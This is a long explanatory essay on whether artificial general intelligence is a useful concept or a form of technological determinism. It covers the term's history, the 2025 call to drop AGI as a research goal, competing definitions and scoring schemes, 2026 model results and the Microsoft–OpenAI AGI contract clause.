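# Is artificial general intelligence a useful concept, or a form of technological determinism?

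## What AGI and technological determinism mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive tasks. There is no agreed test for it. AI companies use the term for what they are trying to build, forecasters predict when it will arrive, and some contracts and policy proposals depend on it. Some critics draw on an older debate in the history and sociology of technology and accuse people who talk about AGI of technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and that society must adapt to it. Both terms have had more than one meaning, and the accusation is hard to assess until those meanings are separated.

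### The origin of the term AGI

The earliest known use of "artificial general intelligence" is in Mark Gubrud's 1997 paper *Nanotechnology and International Security*, which argued that molecular manufacturing and advanced AI could set off an arms race that nuclear deterrence would not contain. Gubrud, then at the University of Maryland, prepared the paper for the Fifth Foresight Conference on Molecular Nanotechnology, and AI was the smaller of its two subjects. The paper defined advanced artificial general intelligence as machines at least as complex and as fast as the human brain, able to pick up general knowledge and reason with it, and usable in almost any industrial or military job that would otherwise need a human mind. Gubrud's examples included running a mine, flying an airplane and planning a battle. The machines did not have to copy the brain or be conscious, as long as they could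 do such jobs in a person's place.

The phrase spread from a different source, a book on ambitious approaches to machine intelligence that the AI researcher Ben Goertzel and his co-editor, Cassio Pennachin, were preparing around 2002. Their working title was "Real AI", which Goertzel thought would cause too much offence. Goertzel recounts in *Who coined the term "AGI"?* that he emailed friends for a better title, and Shane Legg, later a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, suggested "artificial general intelligence". Goertzel heard about Gubrud's paper only some years later. The obvious alternative was "strong AI", which the futurist Ray Kurzweil used. But it implied that existing programs were weak, which seemed unfair to a chess champion like Deep Blue, and philosophers already used it for the thesis that a system that behaves as if it has a mind really has one.

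Goertzel, who did most to popularise the term AGI, was not especially happy with it either. He objected that no real system is totally general and that nobody has a clear idea what "intelligence" means (Legg and a colleague once collected more than 70 definitions of it). The complaint that AGI is vague is therefore about as old as the term.

A small research community formed around the term. Goertzel told Muehlhauser (2013), in *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field*, that a first workshop, in Bethesda, Maryland, in 2006, revealed how many AI researchers had AGI ambitions but kept quiet about them to protect their reputations. The first full conference followed in Memphis in 2008. Earlier discussions of "human-level AI" had tended to tie the goal to one favoured approach. Goertzel deliberately kept these meetings neutral about method, so that researchers who used formal logic and those who modelled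 the brain would both attend. This neutrality probably helped the community grow, but it also meant that the term had to stay loose enough for all of them.

The most often quoted definition of AGI now comes from OpenAI's charter, published in April 2018, which defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The Next Web's *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines* (2018) put this more simply, as a wish to make machines smarter than people. The two are not equivalent, because OpenAI's definition covers only paid work, which leaves out much of what human minds do. The definition also doesn't specify how much work counts as "most". And what counts as economically valuable can change as machines make some kinds of work cheap, so the standard may change while developers are trying to meet it.

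OpenAI has worded its definition of AGI in different ways. *The OpenAI Mission*, written by two of the company's founders, Brockman and Sutskever, when it set up a new legal structure to raise capital, has "automated systems" where the charter has "highly autonomous systems". The difference matters because software that did most office work under close human direction might count as automated but would hardly count as highly autonomous. OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* uses "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", a definition that does not mention work. When the chief executive, Altman (2026), restated the company's mission in *Our principles* in April 2026, he included AGI but did not define it.

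Some of the confusion about AGI comes from conflating how general a system is with how good it is. Musser reports in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (Scientific American, September 2026) that Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google distinguishes the two. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow. The first large language models (systems that learn to predict the next word of a text) were general but barely articulate. Many people now say AGI when they mean superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best human abilities in nearly every field. Musser concludes that AGI arrived several years ago by some of the older definitions, but that today's systems still lack essential faculties by others.

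### Two claims inside technological determinism

Technological determinism is ambiguous in a different way. The sociologists MacKenzie and Wajcman (1999), in *Introductory essay*, divide it into two theories. The first is a theory of technology, that technical change follows its own path, driven by science or by an internal logic, and reaches society from outside. The second is a theory of society, that technical change then determines how people live together. A person can believe either theory without the other. The historian Hughes (1991), in *From Deterministic Dynamos to Seamless-Web Systems*, uses only the second, defining determinism as the belief that technology is the ultimate cause of social change.

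The standard example of technological determinism as a theory of society is the stirrup. The historian Lynn White argued in 1962 that this small device brought about feudalism in western Europe. Before the stirrup, a rider who swung a sword too hard was liable to fall off. The stirrup made horse and rider a single fighting unit, which made mounted shock combat possible. But that way of fighting was expensive, since it required armour, war horses and years of training, so society had to reorganise around a landed class of warriors who could afford it.

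MacKenzie and Wajcman think the story works better as a parable than as history. Anglo-Saxon England had no such transformation before the Norman Conquest. Where feudalism did develop, it needed other conditions, including a decline in trade that left land as the only reliable source of wealth, and rulers able to seize land and hand it out. The case therefore counts against "hard" determinism, the view that technology is enough by itself to produce the social result. It is compatible with "soft" determinism, the weaker view that technology is one cause among several, and sometimes a large one. A soft determinist can say that the stirrup made a certain kind of warrior possible, but that feudalism also depended on Frankish politics and economics.

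The classic statement of determinism as a theory of technology came in 1922 from the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas. They noticed that several people often invent the same thing independently, and inferred that an invention must come once its components exist. "Given the boat and the steam engine," they asked, "is not the steamboat inevitable?" MacKenzie and Wajcman report one reply, that inventions which look identical often turn out to differ in important ways. The steamboat is itself an example. Hughes describes how the economic historian Louis Hunter compared the steamboats of the American east coast with those of the Mississippi and found that they differed in technical detail because the waters differed. Perhaps some steamboat was bound to appear, but it does not follow that any particular design or use was.

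The weak form of this theory, which is harder to dismiss, is that people have less control than they like to think over the order of inventions and, very roughly, their timing. It leaves open the exact form an invention takes and what anyone does with it. Allan Dafoe, a social scientist who studied determinism before moving to Google DeepMind, gave examples in a 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin. Nuclear power could hardly have come before coal power. Some of the central ideas behind neural networks (the kind of program on which current AI rests) existed long before computing was cheap enough to make them useful, and once it was, many graduate students could have stumbled on what was missing.

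Claims about AGI fall on both sides of this division. "AGI will transform work" belongs to the theory of society, and few of the critics would dispute its soft version. "AGI is coming" belongs to the theory of technology, which MacKenzie and Wajcman reject more firmly. They worry about its political effect. If people believe that technology changes on its own, they will think about how to adapt to it instead of how to shape it, and a large part of how they live will drop out of public debate. Wiblin suggested a moral version of the same worry, that people could use "it's going to happen anyway" to excuse their part in making it happen.

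People mostly use the label "technological determinist" for others, and very few apply it to themselves. Dafoe recalled that when he arrived at Cornell as a doctoral student, hoping to explain long-run patterns in history, his department told him determinism was a straw man that no serious scholar held. Anyone who applies the label to talk of AGI therefore has to show the determinism in what someone has written.

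### Social construction and momentum

The department's own view was a version of social constructivism, the main rival to determinism since the 1980s. Hughes and the sociologists Wiebe Bijker and Trevor Pinch edited its landmark collection in 1987. Zachary (2014) explains in *Remembering Thomas P. Hughes* that by "socially constructed" they meant that institutions, politics, economics and culture shape a technology, and that the technology shapes them in turn. Constructivists tend to study in detail the early years of a device, when several groups had different ideas of what it was for, and they find dead ends and detours in its development. A favourite case is the bicycle, which was not guaranteed to end up looking as it does.

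Hughes's own research gives a concrete example of the method. In the years before the First World War, ships now had iron hulls and electric motors, whose magnetic fields threw off the compass. Guns could also fire further, so compass errors mattered more. A naval arms race provided research money, and Elmer Sperry and other inventors developed the gyrocompass, which does not depend on magnetism. Sperry repeatedly found that established manufacturers would not take on such new devices, so he had to create companies to make and sell them. Because earlier technology had created the problem and politics had helped fund the solution, Hughes saw no point in asking which was the dominant cause. He preferred to speak of sociotechnical systems, in which machines, firms, laws and habits are all parts.

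*Thomas Hughes on electric power as a sociotechnical system* (2020) summarises the argument of Hughes's history of electric power that technology does not drive itself, because a system's course depends on social pressures as well as on what the science and materials allow. Large systems do, however, acquire what Hughes called momentum. While a system is young, people can still choose among several directions for it. Later, changing course becomes expensive because companies have invested in the system, workers have trained for it and towns have grown up around it. The dependence of American cities on the car is the usual example. A mature system can therefore look the way determinists describe all technology, even though people's choices shaped it.

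Momentum is a helpful idea for the AGI debate because it turns a philosophical question into one about timing, namely how much money, law and habit have already gathered around one way of developing AI. Dafoe, however, suspects that historians exaggerate how far early choices lock a society in, and that the winning technology was often just the more practical one. He also points to a case from Hughes's own work in which a well-established system changed course. Britain long kept small, local power stations, which arguably suited its traditions of local democracy. It switched to a national grid when the cost of staying local, with added pressure from the crisis of war, outweighed local preference.

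Determinists and constructivists may disagree partly because they work at different scales. Dafoe told Wiblin that scholars who study particular people and decisions usually reach constructivist conclusions, while those who study centuries usually reach more determinist ones. He compared this to studying the sea, where wind and falling stones explain the ripples and the moon explains the tides. If this is correct, the fact that engineers argued over the design of a particular AI model is weak evidence about whether anybody could have stopped the general trend. Nor does a smooth trend line reveal much about how free the engineers were.

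### Forecast, inevitability claim, recommendation

Debate about AGI conflates three kinds of statement. "AGI will come by year X if present trends continue" is a conditional forecast. "We ought to build AGI" is a recommendation. "AGI will come whatever anyone does" is a claim of inevitability, and it is the only one of the three that is determinist.

The conditional forecast, the inevitability claim and the recommendation to build AGI can each be wrong for different reasons. Suppose governments closed the largest data centres and AGI never arrived. The inevitability claim would be false, but the conditional forecast would not be refuted, because the trends it assumes would not have continued. It would be refuted only if those trends continued to year X without producing AGI. The recommendation might be good or bad advice in either case, but it presupposes that people have a choice. Someone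 who thinks AGI is inevitable cannot sensibly urge humanity to build it, but can urge a particular company or country to build it first or more carefully. "It is coming anyway, so it had better be us" is an argument of this type, and it depends entirely on the premise that AGI is inevitable.

In practice, people tend to drop the "if" from a conditional forecast. A forecaster may consider continued investment so likely that it is hardly worth mentioning, and readers then take the forecast as unconditional. On an intermediate view, nobody has to build AGI, but those who hold back lose out to rivals, which is roughly how Dafoe thinks economic and military competition works. That forecast is still conditional, but no single actor can change the condition, so for a small country or a single company it may differ little from inevitability.

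Forecasts can also affect what they forecast. A self-fulfilling expectation is a prediction that attracts money, talent or policy that helps make it true. A shared public vision of the future, which scholars call a sociotechnical imaginary, can have the same effect on a larger scale. The early AGI community offers a modest example. Goertzel told Muehlhauser that he and his collaborator Bruce Klein organised the 2006 workshop partly to raise AGI's profile and make fundraising easier, because Klein had been struggling to find investors for their research.

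The first use of the term AGI suggests that the term need not push people towards believing AGI is inevitable. Gubrud wrote that such systems "may be developed" in the first few decades of the twenty-first century, and offered the forecast as a reason for arms control and a treaty against weapons in space. In the same paper, Gubrud made a determinist claim about the Cold War: "It was technology, not policy, that forced the doctrine of deterrence on us". But Gubrud added that technology had determined the outlines of the nuclear arms race only after the decision to pursue nuclear confrontation had been made. This is a soft determinism, which left room for the government action that the paper was written to encourage.

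OpenAI's documents are harder to classify. In its charter, OpenAI called the timeline "uncertain" and said it would try to build AGI itself, but did not claim that AGI was certain to come. Yet the fears it stated were about who builds AGI and how hastily, and it did not mention the possibility that nobody will build it or that nobody should. Altman's principles of 2026 include the line "society and technology co-evolve", which is close to Hughes's view. Altman also allows for periods when developers would have to solve safety problems before going further. But he largely takes the technology for granted. The future he calls "not guaranteed" is one of widespread flourishing, and the choice he presents is between a few companies controlling superintelligence and many people sharing in it.

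In the interview with Wiblin, Dafoe summarized the critics as arguing that speaking of AGI as though it were bound to come deprives citizens of the chance to imagine AI differently. He answered that reformers with a naive picture of what is possible will waste their effort where the system resists change most. These points are compatible, and which one matters more is a factual question that depends on how strongly the system resists.

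### What the concept might be useful for

Whether AGI is a useful concept depends on what it is used for. A research goal can be vague, and for Goertzel's community vagueness was almost an advantage. A legal trigger, meaning a clause in a contract or statute that takes effect when AGI arrives, needs a test that a judge could apply. As a warning sign for governments, AGI has to appear early enough, and close enough to the actual danger, for them to act. A forecast of AGI needs a definition that stays the same for as long as the forecast runs, or no one can tell whether the forecast was right.

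One passage in the charter combines several of these uses. OpenAI promised to stop competing with, and start helping, any project that shared its values and concern for safety and came close to building AGI first. It left the details to case-by-case agreements, but said a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. The promise therefore depends on a forecast of when AGI will be built, although there is no agreed test for AGI.

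Anthropomorphism is the habit of describing non-human things in terms of human minds, motives or roles. It is separate from technological determinism, because a person could stop comparing AI to people entirely and still think its development unstoppable. A definition that measures machines against human work also does not imply that they will resemble humans internally, and Gubrud expected them to be "only roughly anthropomorphic".

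## AGI as a goal for research: the 2025 call to drop it

A loose definition of AGI suited Goertzel's small research community. AGI has since become the stated aim of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which have far more money, and some researchers think the loose definition now does harm. In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) argued that the field should give up AGI as its guiding aim. The sixteen authors work at universities, non-profits and companies such as Google and Hugging Face, and their paper appeared at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), one of the field's main conferences.

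"Stop Treating 'AGI' as the North-Star Goal of AI Research" argues that a focus on AGI makes it harder for researchers to choose good goals. A north-star goal is a single distant aim that orients a whole field. The paper does not argue that AGI is impossible. It also declines to define AGI, though an appendix collects nineteen definitions and critiques by other people. It describes six "traps" in goal-setting and argues that talk of AGI aggravates all of them. This argument requires evidence both that each trap exists and that AGI makes it worse, and most of the paper's evidence is that the traps exist.

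### The six traps

The *illusion of consensus* arises when people share a word and wrongly assume that they share a goal. The example is AGI, a term that journalists and marketing departments use as though everyone knew what it meant, although the neuroscientist Christopher Summerfield writes that "nobody really knows exactly what an AGI would look like". The appendix is good evidence of disagreement, since one entry requires a machine to make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen and another requires it to be conscious. It is weaker evidence of an illusion, because it doesn't show that the shared word has misled people. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues write that the "vast majority" of references to AGI involve this illusion, but they give no count.

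*Supercharging bad science* means that vague concepts make weak experiments weaker. If nobody has specified what would count as imagination, a researcher can present almost any result as a sign of it. The paper's example is a 2022 study whose authors described a model as able to link particular objects with their wider visual context, and took this as evidence of imagination. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues also describe two confusions they consider common in machine learning. Researchers present an engineering achievement, such as a program that scores well, as though it had tested a scientific hypothesis, and they present exploratory work as though it had confirmed a prediction made in advance. Other methodologists had already described both faults in machine learning generally. The "supercharging" is an inference, because Blili-Hamelin and colleagues do not compare papers about AGI with other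 papers.

Researchers fall into the trap of *presuming value-neutrality* when they treat a political or ethical choice as a technical one. The example is "universal intelligence", a family of proposed measures of intelligence, including one by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, that would apply to any agent. The argument for this trap is conceptual, and it is hard to see what experiment could confirm or refute it.

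In a *goal lottery*, a field adopts a goal because of luck or incentives rather than its merits. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues put OpenAI's definition, which emphasizes economically valuable work, in this category. They also include the race for top scores on benchmarks (fixed sets of test tasks). Benchmark scores are often a poor guide to how a model performs in real use, partly because test questions leak into training data, but a top score brings money and reputation. As historical evidence, they point out that researchers neglected neural networks for decades while industry invested heavily in expert systems, an earlier kind of AI. This shows that a field can neglect a good idea for bad reasons. But it is an awkward precedent for a case against today's AGI companies, because they build on neural networks.

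Developers incur *generality debt* when they rely on a tool's flexibility to put off deciding what it is for. The name comes from technical debt, the programmer's term for shortcuts that somebody has to repair later. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues borrow an example from Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres: an engineer can test a product under its standard operating conditions, but a "universal algorithm for learning and acting in any environment" has none.

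*Normalized exclusion* is the habit of leaving affected communities and other disciplines out of decisions about what to build. The example is image-recognition software, from Google and other companies, that labelled Black people as gorillas. Journalists reported the fault in 2015, and it persisted more than eight years later. None of the other traps has such direct evidence of harm. But photo-labelling is a narrow task, and nothing suggests that the companies built the software to pursue AGI. The connection with AGI depends on further arguments. Companies that promise a system for everybody consult very few people about it, and they may choose measures of success that suit them, such as the $100 billion in profits that OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly agreed on. The computing power needed to train leading models also grows so fast that even top universities cannot keep up.

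Within generality debt, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues distinguish eight senses of "generality", probably the most useful part of the paper for judging what has happened since. A system may be general because it performs many tasks, because it can learn any task even if it starts with few, or because it can handle problems absent from its training data. It may also be general because it takes in many kinds of data, such as text, images and sound, or because it can pursue many different goals. Some researchers call a model general when its abilities surprise people. In a sense from the 1960s, a system is general if users can state their problems to it in a general language. A program that had mastered fifty video games would be general in the first sense, but might still fail completely at a new one.

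The paper ends with three recommendations. Researchers should be specific about which scientific, engineering or social goal they are pursuing. They should pursue many goals by many routes, and divide computing power more evenly among them. And more people should help to set the goals, including users, experts from other disciplines, the workers who label data, and those who live with the results. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues accept that a problem like the climate crisis might call for a unifying goal. If AI research must have one, they propose "supporting and benefiting human beings". This goal fits badly with their call for specificity, since it is vaguer than most of the definitions in their appendix.

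### Disagreement about values

Three of the sixteen (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart) had already argued in *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) that people disagree about AGI partly because they value different things. The paper treats intelligence as what philosophers call a thick concept, one that, like health, both describes and evaluates. Calling behaviour intelligent partly means approving of it, so anyone who defines intelligence has to decide which behaviour deserves approval. A definition of AGI also involves a view about which machines are worth building.

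They then look for these decisions in existing definitions. Mustafa Suleyman and Michael Bhaskar proposed a test in which an AI system has to turn $100,000 into $1 million within several months, which makes earning money the measure of ability. Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak's coffee test counts physical skill, which many other definitions leave out. The philosopher Nick Bostrom compares machines with the combined intellect of humanity, whereas most people compare them with one person. Many people also assume that intelligence means skill at reaching goals, whatever the goals are. On that assumption, being able to tell a worthwhile order from a pointless one would not make a machine more intelligent.

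If this is right, two people can agree on everything a machine can do and still disagree about whether it is AGI. In 2023 Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig wrote that language models had achieved the most important parts of AGI, though they admitted the models were weak at arithmetic and often got facts wrong. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus considers arithmetical and logical reasoning essential to AGI, and further tests of those models could not have settled whether translation matters more than arithmetic.

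Some of the disputes are nonetheless factual, such as whether a machine has to copy human thought processes to match human results. *Unsocial Intelligence* suggests that definitions should not prejudge that question. A thick concept is also not necessarily a bad goal, since doctors pursue health without agreeing on exactly what it is. In 2024 the three authors wrote that they did not see value-laden assumptions as a flaw, and mainly asked people to state them openly. The call to drop AGI altogether therefore depends on the traps.

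### Better definitions

The strongest reply is that researchers should keep AGI but define it better. *Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2024), which Google DeepMind first released in November 2023, grades a system's breadth separately from its performance relative to skilled adults. According to Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, a "Competent" general system has to reach the 50th percentile of skilled adults across most tasks, an "Expert" the 90th and a "Virtuoso" the 99th, while a "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone. Systems of around 2024 ranked only as "Emerging AGI". The chess computer Deep Blue ranked as a "Virtuoso" narrow system.

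The framework lets people describe a system as broad and mediocre, or narrow and brilliant, without arguing about whether it is "really" AGI. But according to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel object that it treats breadth as all or nothing. *Unsocial Intelligence* argues that Morris and colleagues wanted a common language for comparing models, assessing risks and measuring progress, but the scale that is best for one of these purposes may not be best for the others. They also left out physical tasks without explaining why.

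In October 2025, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) made a more detailed attempt in *A Definition of AGI*. They define AGI as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. They take their list of abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model that psychologists built over decades by studying which mental test scores rise and fall together. They leave out physical skills, divide the rest into ten domains and give each domain 10 points, so that a score of 100 means AGI.

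| Domain (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

These were still the latest scores on the project's website in August 2026, when it listed no model newer than GPT-5. They are therefore well out of date as a description of current AI, but *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, a paper from November 2026, still takes its figures for a frontier model from the same work. The definition also consists of task descriptions rather than an automatic test, so people have to do the grading by hand, and Hendrycks and colleagues accept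 that different graders may arrive at different totals.

Both models score zero on long-term memory storage because they stop learning once their training ends and start each session with no memory of the last. Developers work around this by putting very long texts in a model's context or giving it a database to search. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions" and think they create an illusion of generality.

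A fixed definition answers some of the complaints about vagueness. Researchers can use it to identify which abilities are missing and to make forecasts that can be checked, unlike most predictions about AGI. For example, Khoja and Hiscott (2025), in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, report that Khoja, who also worked on the definition, saw a 50% chance that a company would release a model scoring above 95 by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030.

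Careful definitions of AGI differ, however. In March 2026 a team at Google DeepMind that included Morris and Legg published another, in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026). It has ten components, as the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues does, but the two lists are different. The new list includes attention, metacognition (a system's knowledge of its own thinking) and social cognition, none of which has its own domain in the earlier scheme. It leaves out speed, which is worth a tenth of the marks for Hendrycks and colleagues, because speed depends partly on hardware. Burnell and colleagues compare systems with a representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school, and they report a profile instead of a single total. So far they have published profiles only of hypothetical systems, because they think existing benchmarks are not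 good enough to produce real ones. Two expert groups working from the psychology of human abilities thus chose different lists within five months of each other, which gives some support to the claim that consensus on AGI is an illusion.

### What an average assumes

Even with an agreed list, somebody has to decide how to combine the scores. Suppose a system scores 100 in nine domains and 0 in memory storage. The ordinary (arithmetic) average adds the scores and divides by ten, which gives 90. The geometric mean multiplies the scores and takes the tenth root, which gives 0 because one of the scores is 0.

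The arithmetic average lets strengths make up for weaknesses, so ten extra points in mathematics count as much as ten extra points in memory. The geometric mean treats every domain as essential, and the first small gains in a weak domain raise the score enormously. If the same system improved from 0 to 1 in memory, its arithmetic average would rise from 90 to 90.1, while its geometric mean would rise from 0 to about 63. Neither number describes the change very well, since the system would still have almost no memory.

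Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposes a compromise. The method raises each domain's score to a power, averages the results and takes the corresponding root. A power of 1 gives the arithmetic mean, and lower powers penalise weak domains more heavily, approaching the geometric mean as the power approaches 0. Fourati averages the resulting scores over all powers from −1 to 1. On this measure, GPT-5 drops from a total of 58 in the figures Fourati used to 24, and GPT-4 drops from 27 to 7.

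These results are less reliable than they look. Fourati replaces every zero with a tiny positive number to stop the formula from collapsing, which gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16 instead of 0. If he had used 1%, the same scores would have given nearly 40. Fourati also notes that 24 is close to the 18% that a version of GPT-5 scored on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, but percentages on two different scales can easily be close by chance.

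Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge the problem, warning that a system that scored 90 with no memory storage would have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend publishing the whole profile alongside the total. They also compare the mind to an engine limited by its weakest part, which supports using something closer to the geometric mean than to the average they use. In *From Checklists to Clusters*, Reynolds (2025) likewise doubts that a system that retains nothing between sessions should be called generally intelligent, whatever its other scores.

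A system that scores 100 in every domain gets 100 whichever average is used, and *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) reads the definition strictly, as requiring parity in every domain. The choice of average and weights does affect claims about progress, such as the claim that GPT-5 was more than halfway to AGI. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) proposes a rival index in which sensing and moving carry half the weight, so a system with perfect reasoning and no body could score at most 50. Which average and weights to use depends on what someone wants the system for. A zero in memory should matter a great deal to a company that needs an assistant to remember a client for months, but it may not matter at all to a mathematician who wants a proof.

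### The rebuttal

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues concede quite a lot to the "improve the definition" view at the end of their paper. They credit Morris and colleagues with setting out disagreements that other people hide, and say they cannot rule out a version of AGI that avoids the traps. They still prefer to drop the goal, for three reasons.

One objection is that people want a north star because it offers a single vision for the field, which conflicts with setting specific goals and with pursuing many of them. The argument about specificity has become harder to defend since the October 2025 definition, which breaks AGI into dozens of small abilities that researchers could work on separately. The argument about pursuing many goals is stronger, because all of those abilities still belong to one picture of what AI should become, an artificial counterpart of an educated person.

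They also argue that careful definitions cannot undo the hype. "Intelligence" and "generality" sound beneficial for almost any purpose, so people with something to sell or something to fear will keep using "AGI" loosely whatever researchers write. Events have supported this prediction. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) observed that when two prominent executives suggested in September 2026 that AGI had arrived, neither named a definition or a test. Several detailed ones were available by then.

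Their last reason is that the quest for AGI draws attention away from what people need. This is less persuasive as it stands, because OpenAI's stated mission is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. Both sides therefore claim to want the same thing and disagree about how to get it. Settling that disagreement would require comparing what general systems do for people with what more specific projects could have done.

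### The results of 2026

Some evidence on that question has emerged since the paper appeared. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model, scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of advanced mathematics problems. Around the same time OpenAI announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. It said that a stronger internal model had generated the proof and that Astra had then formalised and verified it. In November OpenAI reported that its general-purpose GPT-6 models could design new proteins, with specialised models helping to supply sequences and choose candidates. Protein research had been a showcase for narrow AI. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) reproduces a table from *Levels of AGI* that lists AlphaFold,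 which predicts protein structures, as a superhuman narrow system.

These results count in favour of generality in at least two of the eight senses. The range of tasks is wide, since OpenAI tested Astra on software engineering, web browsing and office work as well as mathematics. The task was also new, since no model could have been trained on the solution to a previously unsolved problem. Agüera y Arcas has an explanation for why breadth might help. He told Musser that language is an "AGI-complete" task, because a model cannot predict text well without learning a good deal about the world, and once it has done so people can ask it for almost anything. If this is correct, training a broad model first was a sensible way to get a model that is good at mathematics. That weakens one part of the 2025 paper, which described the value of generality as unclear and called for computing power to be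 spread more evenly across approaches.

It does not refute that part, because nobody has compared general systems with specialised ones given the same budgets. The specialised systems might have done as well or better, and specialised models did contribute to the protein designs. The AGI Society also cautions against adding together the achievements of separate systems, since the proposed Navier–Stokes proof came from a different model from the one OpenAI had released.

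There is also some statistical evidence about generality, but it is thin. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and a single common factor typically accounts for 40 to 60% of the variation in scores. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) looked for the same pattern in language models, treating models as the people and benchmarks as the tests. On four benchmarks, the common factor accounted for 92% of the variation among models from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64% among models from September 2024 onwards, when companies began to release models that reason step by step before answering. This may mean that models have started to specialise. But the later group contained just four models, and Krakauer acknowledges that the high earlier figures could partly reflect overlapping training data or newer models being better at everything. Broad improvement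 is therefore easier to establish than a single underlying ability that could be called general intelligence.

The success of general models does not necessarily vindicate AGI as a goal. Engineers can pursue generality by preferring methods that work on many tasks. AGI adds an endpoint, which its definers set at the level of a human being. The achievements of 2026 did not depend on reaching that level. Astra nearly cleared FrontierMath but scored 41.4% on AutomationBench and 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, two of the other benchmarks that OpenAI reported. Goertzel himself told Musser that "the human level is an arbitrary point". A laboratory that cared only about theorems or proteins could have chosen a general model as the best tool and ignored whatever the model still lacked compared with an educated adult.

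Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 show how unclear it is what would count as reaching AGI. This benchmark requires a program to explore unfamiliar environments and work out the goal for itself. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard setup, and 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning from one request to the next. Hendrycks and colleagues think aids of this kind can hide a missing ability. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including its tools, though they admit this is a little like concluding that a person becomes more intelligent when handed a calculator. The engineers who built the system can use it without settling whether such aids should count.

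The results do support the view that AGI motivates people as a goal. OpenAI has said since 2018 that it is trying to build AGI, and this ambition may have helped it attract staff and money and persist with general methods when narrower products would have made money sooner. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues claimed that a focus on AGI undermines the choice of effective goals, but that claim now looks too strong for engineering goals. A mathematical proof has no bearing on their complaints about who chooses the goals and what values are built into them.

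## Who says AGI has arrived: the Microsoft–OpenAI clause and the announcements of September 2026

Engineers can work towards AGI without agreeing on where it starts, but companies need to agree if their contract depends on it. For years the partnership between OpenAI and Microsoft, one of its main investors, included terms that would change once OpenAI achieved AGI. The two companies rewrote those terms and then, in April 2026, dropped them. Just over four months later OpenAI's president said that AGI had arrived, and by then none of the payments between the companies depended on it.

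### What Microsoft stood to lose

The clause goes back to how OpenAI first paid for its research. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) follows it through the company's public statements. In July 2019 OpenAI explained that it needed a lot of capital for computing power. It thought that building a product to cover the cost would change its focus, so it chose instead to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them. The deal excluded AGI, and Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology if OpenAI achieved it.

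Microsoft's exposure grew over the following years, and by the end of June 2026 it had committed $13 billion to OpenAI and paid $11.9 billion of that, according to Lu (2026), in *OpenAI撑起微软七成AI收入，合作背后竞争升温*, an article for the Chinese business news service Yicai. In 2023 the columnist Matt Levine joked that the clause might lead OpenAI's board to write the investors a cheque for their capped return, say "bye" and go back to running the company for the benefit of humanity. The investors had in fact agreed to those terms.

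A clause like this needs a definition of AGI, and the one in OpenAI's charter, about outperforming humans at most economically valuable work, would be hard to apply in a dispute. In December 2024 the news site The Information reported that the companies had agreed on a more concrete definition in 2023. OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum total profits to which its earliest investors, including Microsoft, were entitled, which came to about $100 billion.

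This is an absurd definition of intelligence, but it makes some sense as a commercial term. Microsoft would keep the technology until OpenAI could pay its early investors in full. Profits, however, depend on prices and competitors as well as ability. A system that could do any office job might earn very little if several rivals sold equally good ones at cost. Companies have also made more than $100 billion from search advertising, which nobody would call AGI. And because the test concerned what the systems *could* earn, somebody would have had to judge a forecast.

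### From a profit figure to a panel, and then to nothing

In October 2025 the companies changed the procedure so that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI (Microsoft, 2025). Microsoft did not name the experts or describe the test they would apply. In February 2026 the companies said that neither the contractual definition nor the process had changed, so The Information's report remained the public's best guide to the definition.

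The panel makes sense because OpenAI had a reason to declare AGI early and Microsoft had a reason to dispute it. A verified finding of AGI would have released OpenAI from sharing its revenue with Microsoft and from selling programmers access to its models only through Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. After October 2025 OpenAI could no longer decide alone whether it had reached AGI, although the panel had no role until OpenAI declared that it had.

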